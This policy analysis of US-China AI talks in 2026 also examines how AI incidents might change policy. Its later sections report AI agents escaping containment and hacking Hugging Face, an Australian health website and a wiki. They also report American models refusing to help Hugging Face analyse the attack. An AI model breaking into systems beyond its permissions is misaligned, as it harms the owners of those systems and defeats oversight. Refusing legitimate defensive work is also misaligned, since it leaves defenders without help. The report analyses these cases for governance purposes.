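Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin that day. The three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, Reuters reported. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February. China has resisted limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Its position resembles the Soviet Union's before SALT I, when a freeze would have preserved American superiority.

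### Chips, copied models and Taiwan

Both governments kept competing despite the warmth at the summits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Greer had already said that chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks, according to Wang Zhiyuan. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to develop its own, AsiaOne reported.

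Keeping chip controls out of the talks probably made an agreement on incidents possible. But the controls affect how fast each country can develop AI, so the two governments would have to discuss them in any serious negotiation about slowing development. China would hardly accept a limit on its best models while the United States restricted its access to chips, and the United States would not drop the restrictions without a way to check how China used the chips.

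The governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique.

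Distillation makes the American lead less secure, the kind of instability that worried Sears. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several. If the American official is right, Washington has less reason to fear that China would overtake it during a joint pause, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from. But the accusation makes American officials less willing to believe Chinese promises. China sent its negotiators to New York twelve days after the accusation, so the dispute did not stop the talks.

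The dispute over Taiwan could do more damage. Beijing claims the island as part of China, the United States sells it weapons, and Taiwanese factories make many of the world's most advanced chips. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid a major disruption to relations, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua.

China has repeatedly cut off talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan. It suspended climate talks and cancelled several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Climate change and nuclear war endanger all of humanity, yet Beijing used the talks about them to apply pressure in a national dispute, and it could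 do the same with talks about AI.

### Shared danger or managed rivalry

Some of what officials said about the dialogue fits a humanity framing. Before the September talks, Bessent offered to discuss "common risks" and expected to cover both openly available models and those that companies keep private, according to Guancha's *US Willing to Discuss AI's "Common Risks" with China* (2026), a Chinese report on his statement to Axios. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says China and US Will Hold AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen in Two Months* (2026) reports that after the talks he said he wanted both sides to agree on how to handle the main risks, starting with AI agents that escape control. Such agents could come from either country's own companies, so neither side can blame only its rival.

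Most of the evidence, however, suggests that the two governments are managing their rivalry in the ordinary way. The AI talks are part of a wider negotiation over tariffs and trade, led by a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier. Senior officials therefore discuss AI regularly, but a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could delay discussion of escaped agents. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue partly as a way to build a relationship of "strategic stability" with Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Days before the New York talks, his ministry had rejected American companies' calls to slow down and told them not to spread panic.

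"Strategic stability" may mean different things in Washington and Beijing. American arms control experts use it for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. Xi uses it more broadly, for a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The two governments agreed at Shenzhen to write an action plan for such a relationship. The plan could include reliable crisis lines, or it could be mostly a Chinese request for the United States to stop restricting its technology.

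Wang Zhiyuan suggests a third origin for the incident channel, a near miss that CNN reported two days before the New York talks. In the spring, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has linked this case to the channel. If it did influence them, they were trying to prevent an accidental clash between two countries, which is a good purpose but does not require believing that AI threatens humanity.

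The dialogue is therefore weak evidence that either government has adopted a humanity framing. Both accept that some AI dangers are shared, which puts them ahead of rivals who refuse to talk, but neither has offered to delay a model, open a laboratory or give up a lead. It would be more convincing if one government alerted the other to a failure in its own best model, because the alert would help the rival and embarrass the government that sent it.

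Still, managing the rivalry has some value for humanity. SALT I began as an effort to make an arms race less dangerous, and it gave officials experience that later negotiators could use. Regular contact over AI might similarly lower each side's estimate of *q*, the chance that the other would cheat. But the superpowers could count each other's missile launchers by satellite, while American and Chinese officials have no comparable way to check each other's progress on AI models.

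### The score for stable relations

The condition of stable strategic relations is **partly met**. It requires rivals to talk regularly, keep crisis lines open and expect no sudden shift in power. Trump and Xi talk regularly, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But their governments have yet to show that the AI incident channel works, and China has broken off other contacts during disputes. Both governments also expect AI to change the balance of power, and China's nuclear arsenal is growing with no treaty to limit it.

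Much of the present calm between the United States and China depends on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the meeting with Xi and Putin a "betrayal of the United States", and his party will control Congress from January 2027. Analysts see the new chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as tests of a fragile détente (CNA 2026, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The trade truce expires on 10 January.

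With this condition only "partly met", agreements that require little sacrifice are still possible, since the superpowers reached the Non-Proliferation Treaty in worse circumstances. A paced slowdown or a halt is much less likely, because each government would be relying on a rival it expects to seek a decisive advantage. The score would rise to "met" if the incident channel kept working during a serious dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and both governments had reason to think neither could use AI to gain a sudden lead. It would fall to "not met" if either government ended the contacts or the two entered an open crisis.

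## What a serious AI incident would do, and why blame matters

An AI accident that killed people could persuade leaders in Washington and Beijing to accept limits they now refuse. It could also end their talks if either government decided the other had caused it. Political scientists have studied how disasters change policy, but mostly within single countries, so their work explains the first possibility better than the second.

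### How a shock changes policy

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of when governments change course in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). They do so when three things that usually develop separately come together: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood. Kingdon called this a policy window. A disaster can open one by making everyone notice a problem. But officials rarely invent a remedy during an emergency. They take up a proposal that somebody has already prepared, and they have to act quickly because attention soon moves on.

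Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time, so nobody can play it down first. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil pollution law, but passed one 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989. Birkland found that hurricanes changed policy less than earthquakes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to promote proposals and hurricane experts had not.

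Rival states would also name a culprit. In a 1989 article on "causal stories", the political scientist Deborah Stone showed that people fight over whether a harm was an accident, a side effect or a deliberate act, because each answer makes someone different responsible for the remedy. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, people could blame the technology, a careless company or a hostile state.

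In the rough model used earlier, what a government blames for a shock can affect whether it accepts a limit. To use invented numbers, suppose a government thinks a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm is 2 per cent likely. A limit that would prevent it is then worth 20 units. Complying would do the government 10 units of harm, and it thinks its rival is 30 per cent likely to cheat, which would do another 50. The expected harm from agreeing is therefore 25 units, so the government refuses. Now suppose a shock doubles its estimate of the danger, which makes the limit worth 40. If the government blames the technology, the expected harm from agreeing stays at 25 and it accepts. If it blames the rival, it may also double its estimate of the chance of cheating, which raises the expected harm to 40. The government then has no clear reason to agree, although it considers the catastrophe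 twice as likely as before.

### The missile crisis, Chernobyl and COVID-19

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The superpowers spent thirteen days close to war before Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove them. In return President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Each government blamed the other, but the facts did not stay in dispute for long, because the American ambassador showed the photographs to the UN Security Council. Both leaders also saw how easily they could lose control of events. Officials in Washington once needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a message from Khrushchev.

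In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Diplomats had been negotiating over tests since 1958. The United States and Britain had offered a similar partial ban two months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. The partial ban avoided an old dispute about inspectors, because states could detect the banned tests from outside the country conducting them, and it let everyone continue testing underground.

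Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to deal with Washington, so the crisis was not the only cause. But Soviet leaders resented having to back down in the crisis, so they built many more long-range missiles over the next few years.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government at first told the world nothing. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. In a speech on 14 May, Gorbachev accused Western governments and media of lying about the disaster, but also called for an international warning system. In September, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. It took effect in October.

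Diplomats could work this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985. It also helped that nobody suspected an attack and everyone knew whose reactor it was. In August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts an unexpectedly frank account of the accident, though they put too much of the blame on the operators rather than the reactor's design. The convention did nothing to make reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

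COVID-19 killed millions of people and worsened relations between the United States and China. In January 2020 Trump thanked Xi for China's efforts and transparency. By March he was calling the disease the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. The Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until July, largely because the two governments disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. In 2025 a WHO expert group complained that China had not provided the data needed to settle the question.

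By 2020, the easiest remedy for a pandemic was already in force: governments had agreed to report health emergencies quickly after the SARS outbreak of 2003, which China at first concealed. China's critics now wanted an inquiry into the origin of the Covid-19 virus, which would have required Beijing to let outsiders search for evidence against it. Australia called for such an inquiry in April 2020, and China soon restricted several Australian exports. WHO members adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations.

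The superpowers also blamed each other in 1962, so blame alone does not explain why these shocks ended so differently. But in 1962 and 1986 the main facts soon became clear, and the remedies imposed the same duties on everyone without requiring anyone to admit fault. In 2020 the facts stayed in dispute, and the main proposal was to investigate who was at fault. The timing may also have mattered, because the pandemic began during a trade war and an American election year, when both governments had reasons to look for someone to blame.

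### How governments responded to the incidents of 2025 and 2026

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Chinese officials replied that their country opposed hacking. In Washington, a House committee asked Amodei to testify. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned that AI would "destroy us" without regulation, and LeCun told him that people who wanted to stifle competition were playing him. Because the accusation came from a company, people in both countries could question its motives. It also blamed a foreign state for using AI as a tool, so better defences were a more obvious remedy than a shared limit on AI.

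The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident, but the company did not know that for several days. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It said it did not know which model was responsible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. It thought the agent might run on one of the openly available models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. It also suspected a leading laboratory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

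OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had done it. Huaqiao Net's *OpenAI Realised Its Model Had Caused Trouble Only After a Chinese AI Came to the Rescue* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters, says that employees found the evidence in internal logs on 18 or 19 July. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it. Delangue then said that he saw "no malicious intent", as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. The affair did not become a dispute between countries because OpenAI confessed quickly and Hugging Face was forgiving.

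The White House said at first that it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Congress moved faster, much as Kingdon would have predicted. Two days after OpenAI's admission, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also make companies report incidents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

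The Trump administration preferred private arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August it was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". It finished a voluntary framework for testing models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 21 September Trump compared the fear that "AI is going to kill us" to warnings about climate change, and rejected both. He said the Justice Department would rein companies in if necessary. Bessent thought the best guarantee of safety was to make companies liable for what they build, while Obama objected that governments do not leave the safety of airlines or drugs to lawsuits. Although an American company had caused the accident, American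 officials consistently used the fear of Chinese dominance to argue against regulation after the hacks, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026).

Attention did not fade as quickly as Kingdon's account suggests, perhaps because new incidents and the companies' own warnings kept renewing it. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley, who chaired it, called for new regulation, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers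 say*, 2026). None of these bills had become law by early December. In November the government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Chinese commentators drew a different lesson from the July attack. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse it because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a Chinese model instead, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a technology analyst told the *Global Times* that the attack exposed structural flaws in America's "closed approach" to AI, and another expert said the two countries needed to cooperate on monitoring risks. Wei Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, suggested in *How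 a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026) that good governance might now matter more than building the strongest model. These writers accepted that the danger crossed borders, but they used the attack mainly to defend Chinese models against American restrictions.

Australia came closest to treating an incident as a warning about the technology itself. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website with health spending statistics. The agent took no personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called it "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!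 PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. His government also looked for someone to blame, and ordered an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against OpenAI. But because OpenAI is a company from an allied country, Australians could blame it without starting a quarrel between governments.

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, whereas OpenAI placed it in June, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a department's general address. Other disclosures also came late. In September Anthropic revealed that one of its models had hacked an outside system in January, which the company had discovered only in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. OpenAI said nothing publicly about agents that had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters exposed them. Officials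 and the public learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but companies usually learn about AI accidents first and can decide when, or whether, to tell anyone.

### Four possible incidents

None of these incidents killed anyone. The table covers four hypothetical incidents that would be worse, each causing deaths or great economic damage. All its entries are conjecture, although events after July 2026 give the first row some support. The last column applies the test for shock events set out earlier.

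| Incident | Likely blame in Washington | Likely blame in Beijing | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American system escapes control | The company | American companies and weak regulation | Partly met |
| A Chinese system escapes control | The Chinese government | Whoever was running the model | Not met |
| A terrorist misuses a model | The terrorist and the model's developer | The terrorist | Met for misuse, but not for loss of control |
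| The source stays unknown | China, if the damage looks deliberate | The United States, if the damage looks deliberate | Partly met at best |

**An American system escapes control.** If most of the victims were American, Congress would have several bills ready and voters would demand action. Trump might still argue that strict rules would help China, but he would find this harder after a disaster China had nothing to do with. Beijing would probably repeat its criticism of American regulation and offer to cooperate. It might react very differently if the system damaged Chinese hospitals or banks. American AI companies work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, so Chinese officials could suspect that an "accident" was a cover for an attack. A delay like OpenAI's in July would increase that suspicion.

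**A Chinese system escapes control.** According to the *Global Times*, American officials were reported to be considering a ban on Chinese models soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, before any accident had occurred. A disaster would strengthen the case for a ban and for tighter chip controls. Local officials in China might hide the accident at first, as they did with SARS, and Americans would take this as proof of bad faith. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so investigators might trace an attack to a Chinese model without learning who was running it or where. Beijing could then truthfully say that a foreigner might be responsible. It could also say that the model had learned its faults from the American models it copied, though this would mean admitting to distillation. Chinese regulators would probably tighten their rules.

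**A terrorist misuses a model.** This incident is the most likely to unite Washington and Beijing, because neither would see its rival as the culprit. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council, with Chinese and American support, ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI to increase both the number of terrorist attacks and their chance of success. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because carrying out an attack is harder than planning one. The two governments would probably respond by keeping powerful models away from outsiders, as Bessent has proposed. But they could disagree about openly available models if the terrorist had used a Chinese one. They would also have little reason to slow their own programmes.

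**The source stays unknown.** Each government would then have to guess, and its guess would depend heavily on what it already believed. Suppose the damage has a pattern that officials would expect in 60 per cent of attacks by their rival but in only 10 per cent of accidents. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was an attack is

*P(attack | pattern) = 0.6a / [0.6a + 0.1(1 − a)]*

where *a* is the chance they gave to an attack before they saw the pattern. Officials who began at 5 per cent would now think an attack 24 per cent likely. Officials who began at 20 per cent would now put it at 60 per cent and might prepare to retaliate. The same evidence could therefore lead trusting officials to keep investigating and suspicious ones to conclude that they were probably under attack.

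EconoTimes reports Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria for alerts, either government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In what they consider the most speculative part of their work, Kempkey and colleagues argue that a war would make it harder to notice that people had lost control of a system, to establish whose system it was and to intervene. Even in peacetime, OpenAI needed about a week to identify its own agents, which is about half as long as the Cuban missile crisis lasted.

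### Whether governments need a warning shot

Some people who want limits on AI expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to recover from. History partly supports them. Moscow refused a partial test ban before the Cuban missile crisis and signed one after it. In September 2026, experts and executives raised the alarm about AI, mostly by describing what could happen next, and no binding limits followed. The superpowers did agree to ban biological weapons without a shared disaster, but strict limits on AI would require larger sacrifices, and leaders may need a severe fright before they accept them.

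The opposing view is that a shock would speed up the race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but Americans took it as proof that they were falling behind in rocketry. Within a year Congress created NASA and voted new money for science education. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned against a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. An AI disaster that seemed to come from China could have a similar effect in Washington. Even without a foreign culprit, governments might respond by building more AI for defence. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for safety standards and independent tests, but also for agencies to make more use of defensive AI, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

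Another difficulty is that nobody can choose the size of the first serious accident. People may get used to a run of incidents that do little harm, and a disaster that nobody could dismiss might come too late for a limit to help.

Both views are partly right, because a shock mainly makes governments more likely to act, while the blame and the available proposals influence what they do. So the case for preparing is stronger than the case for waiting. Companies could agree in advance to preserve their records and let in independent investigators. After the Hugging Face attack, the research organisation METR wrote a 91-page report despite having incomplete access to OpenAI's data. KSL reports that Anthropic promised METR broad access to investigate the company's own incidents. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American investigator, so an accident that affected both countries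 would call for a joint team. Diplomats could also draft measures that all sides could accept without admitting fault, such as equal duties to report escapes and to pause a system until investigators know why it escaped.

### The score for shock events

The shock-event condition is **partly met**. It requires a sudden harm or near miss that the rivals publicly trace to the shared danger. The Hugging Face attack was a near miss, and OpenAI's admission settled who had caused it. Officials on both sides, including TC260 and Bessent, have since treated such cases as a problem with the technology. But Trump dismissed the fears that followed the attack, and Chinese state media blamed American policy. The November 2025 espionage case would not meet the condition by itself, because China rejected the accusation.

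The score would rise to "met" if both governments endorsed the same account of an accident and said publicly that it could have happened to either country's companies. It would fall to "not met" if a disaster went unexplained and each government blamed the other. A single event could change the score in either direction within days, so it is less stable than the other five.
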